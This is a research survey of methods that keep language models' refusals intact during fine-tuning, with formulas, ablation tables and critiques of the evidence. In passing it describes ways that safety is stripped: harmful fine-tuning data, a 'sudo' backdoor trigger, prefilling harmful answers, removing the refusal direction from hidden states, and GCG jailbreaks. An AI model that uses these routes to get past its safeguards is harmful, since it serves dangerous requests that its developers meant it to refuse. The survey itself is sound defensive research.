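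Wang and colleagues intend $c_t$ to be small on benign data, but with 50 tokens their formula keeps it between 0.27 and 0.73, because $I$ lies between 0.02 and 1. When the two values of $I$ agree, $c_t$ is 0.5, so the early part of the reference can be about half no-prompt scores even on clean data. The original decoding method compares numbers of candidate tokens instead of fractions and subtracts a constant, so its mixing can switch off almost completely.

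Whatever the reason, the no-prompt scores made the largest difference in the ablation. Wang and colleagues trained on AGNEWS, which sorts news articles by topic, with 10% harmful examples, and added PACT's components one at a time:

| Penalty | Task accuracy | ASR on StrongREJECT | ASR on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| Only the safety tokens | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
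| With the weights $d(v)$ | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
| With the no-prompt reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| With fading after position $N$ | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting the KL divergence to safety tokens reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench by four points, and the no-prompt reference reduced it by 41. No run combined the no-prompt reference with a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, so the restriction to 50 tokens may not be necessary. The restriction was meant to improve task accuracy but did not. In a separate test, safety was best with 50 tokens and stayed fairly stable up to 1,600.

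The only test on benign data provides little evidence about whether PACT prevents damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean AGNEWS data raised the ASR on HarmBench from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was almost no damage to prevent. With PACT, the ASR was 6.0% and accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

### Constraining one or two words by hand

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a simpler method called Safety Token Regularization. They take "I", "cannot" and "can't" from typical refusals, without ranking the vocabulary, and penalise changes in the raw scores of the corresponding tokens:

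$$L_{\text{STR}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(z^{\text{ref}}_{t,k}-z_{t,k}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{t,k}$ is the score of the $k$-th chosen token at position $t$. Like PACT, the method uses the fine-tuning data as anchor prompts, but its penalty is zero when training begins.

This penalty detects a uniform fall in the safety tokens' scores, which PACT's formula does not, but it doesn't detect a rise in the other tokens' scores. Either change could produce the fine-tuned model in the "I" and "Sorry" example. If both safety scores fall by 4.5, the penalty is about 41, but if all the other scores rise by 4.5 instead, the penalty is zero even though the probabilities are the same.

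Bach and Tran tested the method with LoRA on Alpaca, which is benign, and on 100 purely harmful examples. A safety classifier judged the answers:

| Training data and model | Before | LoRA alone | "I" constrained | "cannot" constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat, rank 16 | 0.0% | 23.7% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat, rank 32 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rank 16 | 1.4% | 13.8% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
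| Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rank 32 | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

The rank is the inner dimension of LoRA's thin matrices, and a higher rank means more trainable weights. Constraining both words on the harmful data lowered the last result to 4.0%.

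This is much better evidence about benign fine-tuning than PACT's, because ordinary training did real damage to safety here and constraining a single word prevented most of it. On Alpaca, the constraint raised the loss on held-out examples only from 0.79 to 0.80 or 0.81. That comparison measured safety by keyword matching, which is a particularly poor measure for this method because the penalty preserves the same words that keyword matching detects. The classifier results in the table avoid this problem.

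However, constraining randomly chosen tokens also made Llama-2 safer after training on Alpaca. Bach and Tran say the mechanism is uncertain and suggest that preserving any information from the original model may help. If so, part of the benefit does not depend on refusal words. The choice of word also mattered little in the table. "Cannot" worked about as well as "I" on Llama-3.1, although PACT's ranking suggests that this model usually refuses with "can't".

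Their experiments on commonsense questions support the same conclusion. With LoRA alone, average accuracy fell from 66.8% at rank 16 to 50.8% at rank 32, a sign of unstable training. With the penalty, it was 67.8% at rank 16 and 67.5% at rank 32. The constraint evidently makes training more stable in general, and Qi and colleagues' warm-up results showed that gentler training alone can prevent much of the damage from benign data.

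PACT's random-token test doesn't contradict this. The test raised the scores of random tokens in a finished model, which would not be expected to produce refusals. A penalty during training changes the shared weights and can affect every output. Wang and colleagues did not train with a penalty on random tokens, so their experiments cannot show how much of PACT's effect comes from its choice of tokens.

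Both methods may have an advantage over an ordinary KL penalty when the anchor text is benign, because they can constrain refusal words even where nobody would expect a refusal. In the middle of an arithmetic answer, the aligned model might give "cannot" a probability of one in a million. If fine-tuning makes the word a hundred times less likely, the full KL penalty grows by only a few millionths of a nat. The Safety Token Regularization penalty would grow by about 21 if the other scores stayed the same, and PACT would also penalize the change if it altered the probability ratios within its set of tokens.

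### Other languages and other safe answers

All the words in the published lists are English. A refusal in Spanish or Hindi uses mostly different tokens, which neither penalty constrains directly. Developers could repeat PACT's ranking with prompts and answers in each language, but the token set would have to grow, and the average would be weighted towards whichever language supplied the most text. Neither paper reports results in other languages. English refusals such as "That would be dangerous" or "Please don't try this" also use tokens that the penalties don't constrain directly.

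Many safe answers are not refusals. A model may respond to a message about self-harm with support and a helpline number, or explain in general terms how a poison works while leaving out the recipe. No short list of tokens distinguishes these answers from harmful ones. A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary, computed on suitable prompts, compares the fine-tuned model with the safety-aligned model on such answers.

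A word list can also constrain too much. "I" and "can" are among the most common words in conversation, so a model learning to write dialogue may need to change the scores that the penalty holds in place. *Token-Level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* avoids a fixed list by filtering the training data. It compares each training token's loss under a model with degraded safety and under a model trained for usefulness, then removes the tokens this comparison marks as unsafe. Because it judges each token in context, it can remove a word from one sentence and keep it in another.

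## What does matching hidden states preserve, and at which layer?

PACT and Safety Token Regularization constrain a few of the scores that the unembedding layer computes. Those scores all come from one vector, the final hidden state, so a developer can instead penalise changes to that vector or to the hidden states of earlier layers. The choice of layer greatly affects how many harmful answers the penalty prevents. In one experiment with poisoned data, a penalty at the last layer prevented more than 90% of them, while a penalty two layers earlier prevented less than 20%.

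### Defining the distance

For an input $x$, a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$ and a set of token positions $T$, the usual penalty is a squared distance:

$$d(\theta,\theta_{\text{ref}};x)=\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\sum_{t\in T}\big\|h^{\ell}_{t}(x)-h^{\ell,\text{ref}}_{t}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h^{\ell}_{t}(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's hidden state for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $h^{\ell,\text{ref}}_{t}(x)$ is the reference model's. The penalty's gradient with respect to a hidden state is $2(h-h^{\text{ref}})$, which pulls the state straight back towards $h^{\text{ref}}$. Backpropagation applies this pull to the weights in layer $\ell$ and below. Weights in later layers cannot affect the state at $\ell$, so the penalty does not act on them.

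In a language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token of the prompt is the first whose state can reflect the whole request. This makes it a natural place to compare the models' hidden states. To compare them at later positions, the developer has to supply a response for both models to process, as with a KL penalty.

Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a plain sum of squared distances over layers mostly measures change in the later layers. Dividing each state by its own length gives the layers more equal weight, but the penalty then misses any change in length alone. Some methods also divide the squared distance by the number of dimensions, giving a mean squared error. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, this makes the penalty 4,096 times smaller, so a penalty strength is hard to interpret without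 the exact formula.

### Preserving the features of image models

This kind of penalty came to safety research from work on image models. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, on ten image-classification tasks. To measure what the model had forgotten, they froze the fine-tuned image encoder, trained a linear classifier on its features for a different dataset, and compared the accuracy with the original encoder's.

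Their method, LDIFS (short for $\ell_2$ distance in feature space), takes the hidden states of all tokens at five layers, scales each layer's features to length one and penalises the squared distance from the original model's features. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with the proximal penalty on weights. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the fine-tuning task, followed by the average change in accuracy on other datasets, in percentage points:

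| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary | Weight distance penalised | Feature distance penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 98.87 / −3.75 | 98.20 / −0.85 | 98.22 / +1.32 |
| House numbers | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| Traffic signs | 98.53 / −0.94 | 95.00 / +1.18 | 97.81 / +1.27 |
| Car models | 84.95 / −0.63 | 83.87 / +0.47 | 85.26 / −0.18 |

The feature penalty usually preserved more than the weight penalty, and in all four cases it reduced task accuracy less. Mukhoti and colleagues had expected this, because very different weights can compute nearly the same function. They computed the feature penalty only on the fine-tuning images, yet the features stayed close to the original model's on other datasets too. Matching only the last layer worked much less well and let the features at earlier layers drift.

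Preserving features in this sense is easier than preserving refusals. The test trains a new classifier each time, so it can detect information that remains in the features even if it has moved. A language model's unembedding layer does not adapt in this way, so if the information that a request is dangerous survives but no longer raises the score of a refusal, the model will comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* showed that a model can represent its own answer as harmful and still continue it.

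Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to future work. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues have since tried feature distance in language models, as a defence against the broad misbehaviour that training on a narrow task can cause (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025).

### Does drift cause the loss of safety?

In the image experiments, the methods whose features moved furthest also forgot the most. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found a similar pattern in language models. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with a growing share of harmful examples, and measured how far the outputs of its attention layers had moved on the safety data. As the share of harmful examples grew, the outputs moved further and the model gave harmful answers more often. They conjectured that the drift causes the rise in harmful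 answers, because the changed outputs no longer carry the right information about the input.

Their remedy acts before the user's fine-tuning, during safety training, and has two steps for each batch of safe examples:

1. Run the model normally and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every layer's output. Shift the outputs in the direction that raises the loss fastest, with a total shift of length $\rho$.
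2. Run the model again with these shifts in place, and update the weights to lower the loss.

The model thus learns to give safe answers even when something disturbs its hidden states. This training prepares the model for drift, but unlike anchoring, it does not compare the model with a reference or limit how far it moves once the user's fine-tuning begins. Each training step takes about twice as long, but the provider does this training only once for all its users.

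With 10% harmful examples in the user's data, the model prepared with Vaccine gave harmful answers to 48.2% of test prompts, compared with 55.2% after ordinary safety training. On clean film-review data, the figures were 42.4% and 48.6%. The gap on clean data is little evidence of protection during fine-tuning, because the two models probably differed by about as much before fine-tuning. The Vaccine model started at 43.8%, so the reviews did not make it more harmful, and Huang and colleagues note that clean data did not break the ordinary model's alignment either.

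Lu and colleagues directly tested the conjecture about drift. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples and penalised the distance between its hidden states and the aligned model's across all layers. At step 120, the average distance was about 35 and the harmful score was 12%. Later in the same run, the harmful score had risen to 59% with the distance still about 35. A second model, trained on 500 film reviews without any penalty, drifted further than the one trained on harmful examples.

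The second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because only the harmful run had a penalty limiting its drift. The first comparison doesn't have this problem because it was made within a single run, where the model became far more harmful while its drift hardly changed.

A distance records how far a state has moved and discards the direction, which is why this can happen. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and the first alone sets the log-odds of refusing:

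| Model | Hidden state | Distance from reference | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (2.2, 0) | 0 | 90% |
| After benign training | (2.2, 5) | 5 | 90% |
| Early in harmful training | (2.2, 3) | 3 | 90% |
| Late in harmful training | (−0.8, 0) | 3 | 31% |

The benign model has moved furthest, but it refuses as often as before. The harmful model moves from a harmless position to a dangerous one while its distance stays at 3. In real hidden states, the effect of a shift can depend much more on its direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of length 35 typically moves a state by only about 0.5 along any given direction, but a shift of the same length in that direction moves it by the full 35.

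The finding is compatible with the correlation in *Vaccine*. Huang and colleagues observed models that were free to drift, and those trained on more harmful data drifted further. Lu and colleagues penalised the drift, but training still restored harmful behaviour through changes that the penalty allowed. Their result shows that a limit loose enough to allow a distance of 35 also allows a great deal of harm. It doesn't show that a tight limit would fail, since a model whose hidden states never moved would answer exactly as before.

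### Anchoring only the final state

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which Lu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, penalises drift at one layer and one token. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model processes a handful of harmful prompts, such as "How to make a homemade bomb?", and the developer stores its final hidden state at the last token of each. Training then minimises

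$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the current model's final state at that same token and $P$ is the set of harmful prompts. The main experiments used eight prompts and $\lambda=50$. The reference model does its work once, in advance, so it takes up no memory during training.

Lu and colleagues moved the penalty from layer to layer in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained with LoRA on film reviews, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data:

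| Layer with the penalty | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| 2 | 76.8% |
| 30 | 55.9% |
| 32 (last) | 5.8% |

Matching hidden states at any of the earlier layers tested left the harmful score above 50%. Matching them at the last layer reduced it to 5.8%, and accuracy on the reviews was only half a point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

They explain the pattern by how a transformer passes information upward. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a later layer can add whatever a penalty at an earlier layer has kept out. With the penalty at layer 30, the weights in layers 31 and 32 can still change to do this. Those two layers also use the hidden states of the prompt's other tokens, which the penalty does not constrain. With the penalty at layer 32, no later layer can undo the constraint, and the frozen unembedding layer turns the state directly into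 scores.

Another of their experiments suggests that harmful training can work even when the weight updates are tightly restricted. They used LoRA with the smallest possible rank, froze one of its two vectors at random values and trained only the other. Each update could then respond to only a single random direction in a layer's input. In all eight random trials, training on harmful data still raised the harmful score above 65%. Two whole layers may well be enough to produce a similar increase.

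The ablation may exaggerate the advantage of the last layer, though. If early hidden states have smaller norms, the same relative change produces a smaller squared distance there, so the same $\lambda$ constrains them less. A fair comparison would tune $\lambda$ separately at each layer. The penalty in the earlier drift test covered all layers, presumably including the last, and still failed, but its strength was 0.5, a hundredth of what SBR uses. SBR's success may therefore be partly due to its stronger penalty and to computing that penalty on harmful prompts, as well as to the choice of layer.

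The LDIFS results seem to support the opposite choice, since LDIFS did much worse with the last layer alone. The anchor inputs probably explain the difference. LDIFS compares the models on satellite images in order to preserve features of traffic signs. If only the final features of satellite images have to match, the earlier layers can change in ways that cancel out for those images but not for others. SBR compares the models on harmful requests and is meant to preserve how the model handles such requests, so a match at the end of the network is much closer to what the developer wants.

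As with the proximal penalty, a constraint that fails on poisoned data might still be adequate on benign data, because benign fine-tuning does not train later layers to undo it. All runs in the ablation included harmful examples, so it cannot show whether a penalty at layer 20 or 30 would preserve refusals during benign fine-tuning.

### From the final state to the first token

SBR's effect on the model's outputs follows from a short calculation. With a frozen unembedding layer, the score of vocabulary token $i$ is $z_i=w_i\cdot h$, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. If the final state moves by $\Delta h$, the score changes by at most $\|w_i\|\,\|\Delta h\|$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change in any score. The log-ratio of the reference and fine-tuned probabilities for token $i$ is

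$$\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}=\big(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i\big)+\ln\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}}{\sum_j e^{z_j^{\text{ref}}}}$$

The first part is at most $\varepsilon$. The second part is also at most $\varepsilon$, because no term in the upper sum exceeds the matching term in the lower one by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Every log-ratio is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$. The KL divergence is an average of these log-ratios, so

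$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{ref}\,\|\,\text{fine-tuned})\le 2\varepsilon$$

and the same argument works for the other direction. In the worst case, the scores of refusal tokens all fall by $\varepsilon$ and the rest all rise by $\varepsilon$, which divides the odds of refusing by $e^{2\varepsilon}$. If the aligned model starts its answer with a refusal token 90% of the time and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fine-tuned model still does so at least 88% of the time. The share can drop below one half only if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.1.

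The bound applies only to prompts on which the states stay close, which SBR encourages but does not enforce. It also requires the unembedding layer to stay fixed, as it does when LoRA leaves that layer alone. In full fine-tuning, the scores could change even if the final state did not, so the developer would have to freeze the unembedding layer or penalise changes in the scores instead.

A penalty on the distance between final hidden states is stricter than a KL penalty at the same token. Like Safety Token Regularization, it responds to score changes for very rare tokens, which barely affect the KL. If fine-tuning raises the score of "Sure" on a dangerous request, the hidden state has to change, and SBR penalises that change long before "Sure" becomes a common opening. It also penalises harmless changes, such as a switch between two equally good ways of starting a refusal.

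### What happens after the first token?

The final state at the last prompt token determines only the probabilities of the first response token. When the model generates later tokens, its attention layers use the prompt states that enter each layer. The last layer's output goes only to the unembedding layer, which computes the first token's probabilities.

The architecture therefore implies that SBR is close to an output constraint on the first token of the answer to each harmful prompt. Lu and colleagues describe the method more broadly, as keeping the model's responses to dangerous requests anchored to those of the aligned model. A penalty at an earlier layer would be different, because later tokens can attend to the states it constrains.

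Preserving the first token can do much to preserve a refusal, since even a base model usually continues a refusal once it has begun. But the first token often doesn't determine whether the model refuses. A typical Llama refusal starts with the separate tokens "I", "can" and "'t", so a model could match the reference on "I" and then write "I can help you with that". SBR's harmful score was 5.8%, so this rarely happened, and the penalty must protect more than it directly measures. This is probably because a model uses the same weights at every position. To keep the final state in place on a harmful prompt, training has to preserve much of the computation that recognises the request as harmful, and that computation can also support the refusal at the next few tokens.

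SBR also protected against harmful answers to prompts unlike its anchors. In one test, Lu and colleagues trained the model to comply with harmful requests only when they ended in the word "sudo". With ordinary fine-tuning, 65.7% of answers to requests with this trigger were harmful, compared with 4.7% with SBR, although none of its anchor prompts contained the word.

It is less clear how far into a response the protection reaches. Someone who prefills the first words of a harmful answer bypasses the constrained token, and tests of LookAhead Tuning showed that benign fine-tuning can badly weaken a model's ability to recover from such an opening. A model may also start with a neutral sentence, or with an assessment of the request as in *ShallowDefend*, so that only the later text determines how much it reveals.

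Two experiments would help settle the question. The first would replace SBR's distance with a KL penalty on the first response token, using the same harmful prompts. If the two methods preserved refusals equally well, matching hidden states would have no advantage here, and a developer could choose whichever penalty is easier to tune. The second would prefill several tokens of a harmful answer after training with SBR and count how often the model switches to a refusal. If it did so less often than the aligned model, the developer could also compare hidden states at later positions, for example along a text that begins as a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal.

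## Can only the safety-related directions be held in place?

A model has to change some of its hidden states to learn a new task, and a penalty on their full distance from the aligned model's hidden states resists all of these changes. A narrower penalty applies only to changes along directions that separate the prompts a model refuses from those it answers. In one test on benign data, combining such a penalty with 1,000 safety examples kept the attack success rates of three chat models within seven points of their starting values, with almost no loss of task accuracy.

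### Computing the refusal direction

A developer runs the aligned model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. If the mean states at some layer are $\mu$ for harmful prompts and $\nu$ for harmless ones, the refusal direction at that layer is

$$r=\frac{\mu-\nu}{\|\mu-\nu\|}$$

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that adding a large enough multiple of this direction, $r$, to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the component along $r$, which turns a hidden state $h$ into $h-(r\cdot h)\,r$, makes the model answer harmful ones.

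The number $r\cdot h$ is the state's projection onto the direction. A projection penalty limits the change in this number:

$$d=\big(r\cdot h-r\cdot h^{\text{ref}}\big)^2$$

Its gradient with respect to $h$ is a multiple of $r$, so it constrains the state only along the refusal direction. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, that leaves 4,095 dimensions for the task.

Suppose the states have two dimensions, with $\mu=(3,1)$ and $\nu=(-1,-2)$. The difference is $(4,3)$, which has length 5, so $r=(0.8,\,0.6)$. A harmful prompt with the state $(3,1)$ has a projection of 3. Suppose also that only the projection affects refusals, and compare two changes to this state:

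| Change | New state | Distance moved | New projection | Projection penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 5) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | (0.6, −0.8) | 3 | 0 | 9 |

A limit of 4 on the full distance blocks the harmless change and allows the harmful one, whereas the projection penalty applies only to the harmful change.

### Drift of the direction during benign training

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction while fine-tuning the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. They trained with LoRA for ten epochs on benign data, which combined 6,659 reasoning problems from UltraInteract with 10,000 Alpaca examples. At each checkpoint they recomputed the direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original, which is 1 if the direction has not turned.

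The direction turned most during the first epoch and more slowly afterwards. Drift was larger in the deeper layers of the two Llama models and largest in the middle layers of Qwen2. Du and colleagues attribute the early drift to the high loss at the start of training, which causes large weight updates. Qi and colleagues likewise found that most of the damage from two benign datasets came within ten steps.

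Their method, ProCon, computes the original direction $r^\ell$ at every layer and penalises changes in projection at every response token $j$ of the fine-tuning data:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\big|\,r^\ell\cdot h^\ell_j-r^\ell\cdot h^{\ell,\text{ref}}_j\,\big|\Big]$$

The penalty strength is $\alpha$. The formula uses the absolute change rather than its square, so the pull on a state is equally strong whether its projection has moved a little or a lot.

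This loss does not directly stop the direction from turning. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the mean for harmful prompts moves to $(0,5)$ and the mean for harmless prompts stays at $(-1,-2)$. The recomputed direction points along $(1,7)$, and its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.71, even though no projection onto the original direction has changed. In the experiments, ProCon still reduced the turning in all three models, especially in the deeper layers.

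With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2 throughout training, ProCon made the models safer without hurting task performance. Values of 1 or 2 protected more but reduced task accuracy, so Du and colleagues tried applying the strong penalty only in an extra warm-up phase, followed by ten epochs without any penalty. The warm-up took about four epochs for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. Because benign data contain no harmful prompts on which to hold the projection, the researchers also tried adding 1,000 safety examples, which halved the warm-up needed.

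The table gives the average attack success rate over six test sets, four of which use jailbreaks, followed by accuracy on reasoning problems. SWAT, an earlier method by Du and colleagues, shifts early learning to the parts of the model where changes harm safety least.

| Benign training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
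| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| ProCon, constant weak penalty | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| ProCon, strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| SWAT | 27.8% / 66.8% | 31.4% / 76.4% | 55.9% / 75.4% |
| Safety examples, no penalty | 35.3% / 66.8% | not tested | not tested |
| ProCon with warm-up and safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |
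| SWAT with safety examples | 24.8% / 67.2% | 11.0% / 76.8% | 20.9% / 76.2% |

These attack success rates come from keyword matching, but GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers show a similar pattern. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3's average harmfulness rose from 1.16 to 3.73 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 1.36 with the full version of ProCon.

On Llama-2, the projection penalty clearly helps beyond what safety examples do alone. The same comparison on GSM8K gave 51.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, 40.6% with safety examples alone and 9.5% with the full method, which lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. The case is weaker for Llama-3, where a constant penalty alone barely helped. Adding safety examples to it lowered the rate from 62.7% to 12.5%, but there was no run with safety examples alone, so the penalty's contribution to that drop is unknown.

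Du and colleagues conclude that drift of the refusal direction is a main cause of the lost safety. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that a gentle start to training protects the model. The protection lasted through ten epochs with no penalty, and keeping a weak penalty during those epochs changed the attack success rate by only about three points, up or down. They did not compare their method with a plain learning-rate warm-up, which prevented most of the damage on Samsum and SQL in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Penalizing the projection onto a random direction would be another useful control, because Bach and Tran found that constraining random tokens also helped.

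ProCon also worked better when applied to all layers (28.8% attack success rate on Llama-2) than to the last layer alone (48.3%). Safety Bottleneck Regularization worked best at the last layer, probably because it compares the models on harmful prompts. Without safety examples, ProCon compares them on task data. LDIFS did the same for image models, and it also did worse with the last layer alone. Summing over all layers also makes the penalty stronger at the same $\alpha$.

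### Holding a subspace in guard models

Guard models filter another model's inputs by classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. A company might fine-tune a guard on its own harmless documents to adapt it to the company's field. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples for three epochs, with and without a penalty they call Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR).

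FW-SSR holds 32 directions per layer instead of one. To find them at a given layer, Hossain and colleagues take the hidden states of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts and subtract each group's mean. They stack the results with 32 copies of five times the difference between the two means, then compute the 32 directions that account for most of the variation in the stack. The copies ensure that the refusal direction ranks near the top. The remaining directions mostly describe how prompts within a group differ from each other, for example by topic, so calling all 32 safety directions overstates their connection to safety.

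With these directions as the rows of a matrix $U_\ell$, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{FW-SSR}}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_\ell\big\|\hat F_\ell\odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell-h_\ell^{\text{ref}})\big\|^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each of the 32 coordinates by its own weight. The weights average 1, and training re-estimates them every 50 steps. Since the formula squares them, a direction with weight 3 counts nine times as much as one with weight 1. Despite the name, the weights are not the Fisher information that approximates a KL penalty. Each one is the average squared projection of the current hidden states onto its direction. A direction gets a high weight when the states are large along it, whether or not the guard's verdict depends on it.

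The penalty strength starts at 0.1 and rises when the task gradient conflicts with the penalty's gradient. The schedule adjusts it every 20 steps, by at most 2.5% each time. A run of this size has only about 190 weight updates. If each step is a weight update, the strength can only end between 0.08 and 0.125, so the experiment hardly tests the adaptive schedule.

The table gives the share of 20 harmful prompts that each guard refused, and the drift within the 32 directions at the last layer:

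| Guard model | Refusals before | After ordinary tuning | With FW-SSR | Drift, ordinary tuning | Drift with FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 75% | 48.64 | 30.44 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% | 45.99 | 38.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% | 17.21 | 17.17 |

Granite Guardian had the large recovery, and WildGuard's drift hardly changed. Llama Guard refused more often after ordinary fine-tuning than before, but the rise from 5% to 15% amounts to two prompts. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which is a poor fit for models that output verdicts. Before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

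The collapse of Granite Guardian may not be typical damage from benign data. In its last layer, the distance between the mean states for harmful and harmless prompts fell to 0.00. The cosine similarity with the original states and a measure of how similarly the two models arrange the same prompts were also 0.00. One would expect these values if every final hidden state had become zero, perhaps through a numerical error. If so, the 75% would mainly show that the second run did not fail.

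WildGuard provides better evidence of an improvement. On four benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as judge, its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 3.6% with FW-SSR. Hossain and colleagues attribute the improvement over the original model to a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. But the penalty is lowest when the hidden states have not moved at all, so it does not reward a sharper boundary. The fall in drift from 17.21 to 17.17 can hardly explain the result either. The paper does not report accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so the penalty's effect on it is unknown.

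### More than one direction, and directions that move

A penalty on a single direction protects little if refusals also depend on other directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several refusal directions in Gemma-2-2B that can each be removed with almost no change in how the model uses the others. Removing any one of them made the model comply more often than removing a random direction did, though the effect was weaker for directions found later in the search.

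Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. If the similarity is 0.5 and only one direction is penalised, a hidden state can move at right angles to that direction without being penalised, and its projection onto the other direction can fall by 0.87 units for every unit it moves.

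Joad and colleagues' steering experiments partly address this objection. Adding any of the 11 directions to the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and a similar share of harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. They also split the hidden states into simpler features and found a core set common to all kinds of refusal. Holding one direction in place should therefore protect some of the features involved in the others.

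The prompts used to compute the direction matter, though. Removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal usually overturned few of the refusals in a mixed test. Removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overturned 87% of them in Qwen-7B, 70% in Llama-3-8B and 81% in Gemma-2-9B. A developer who uses a single direction should probably compute it from a similarly varied set of prompts.

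*RefusalGuard* answers the objection by holding several directions at once. It leaves all the original weights frozen and trains small modules that edit the hidden states at chosen layers. If the columns of $B$ are the refusal directions at a layer and $\delta$ is an edit, the penalty is $\|B^{\top}\delta\|^2$, so edits at right angles to all of these directions cost nothing. The results on benign data are strong. The ranges below cover three benchmarks of harmful prompts:

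| Benign training | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA / RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 39.0–46.0% | 5.0–7.0% | 78.0% / 74.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% / 79.3% |
| MedQA (medical questions), Llama-3.1-8B | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% / 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions), Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% / 80.4% |

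RefusalGuard differs from LoRA both in adding a penalty and in editing hidden states instead of weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, apparently with harmful training examples, the same kind of hidden-state edits gave an attack success rate of 41% without the penalty and 12% with it. The penalty therefore probably accounts for much of the benefit on clean data too.

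Refusal directions can also move during training, as Du and colleagues observed. *RefusalGuard* measures this movement on a scale from 0 (the same subspace) to 1 (a subspace at right angles to the original). In the test on Llama-3.1-8B, the subspace moved by 0.31 without the penalty and 0.11 with it. All three methods keep the original directions as their target throughout training. *RefusalGuard* argues for this because an updated target could itself drift away from the aligned model.

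Some evidence suggests that the original refusal direction stays useful after fine-tuning. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) found that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which the direction appears. In a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on medical data, adding the original direction at the new layer still cut the success of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, by almost 90%.

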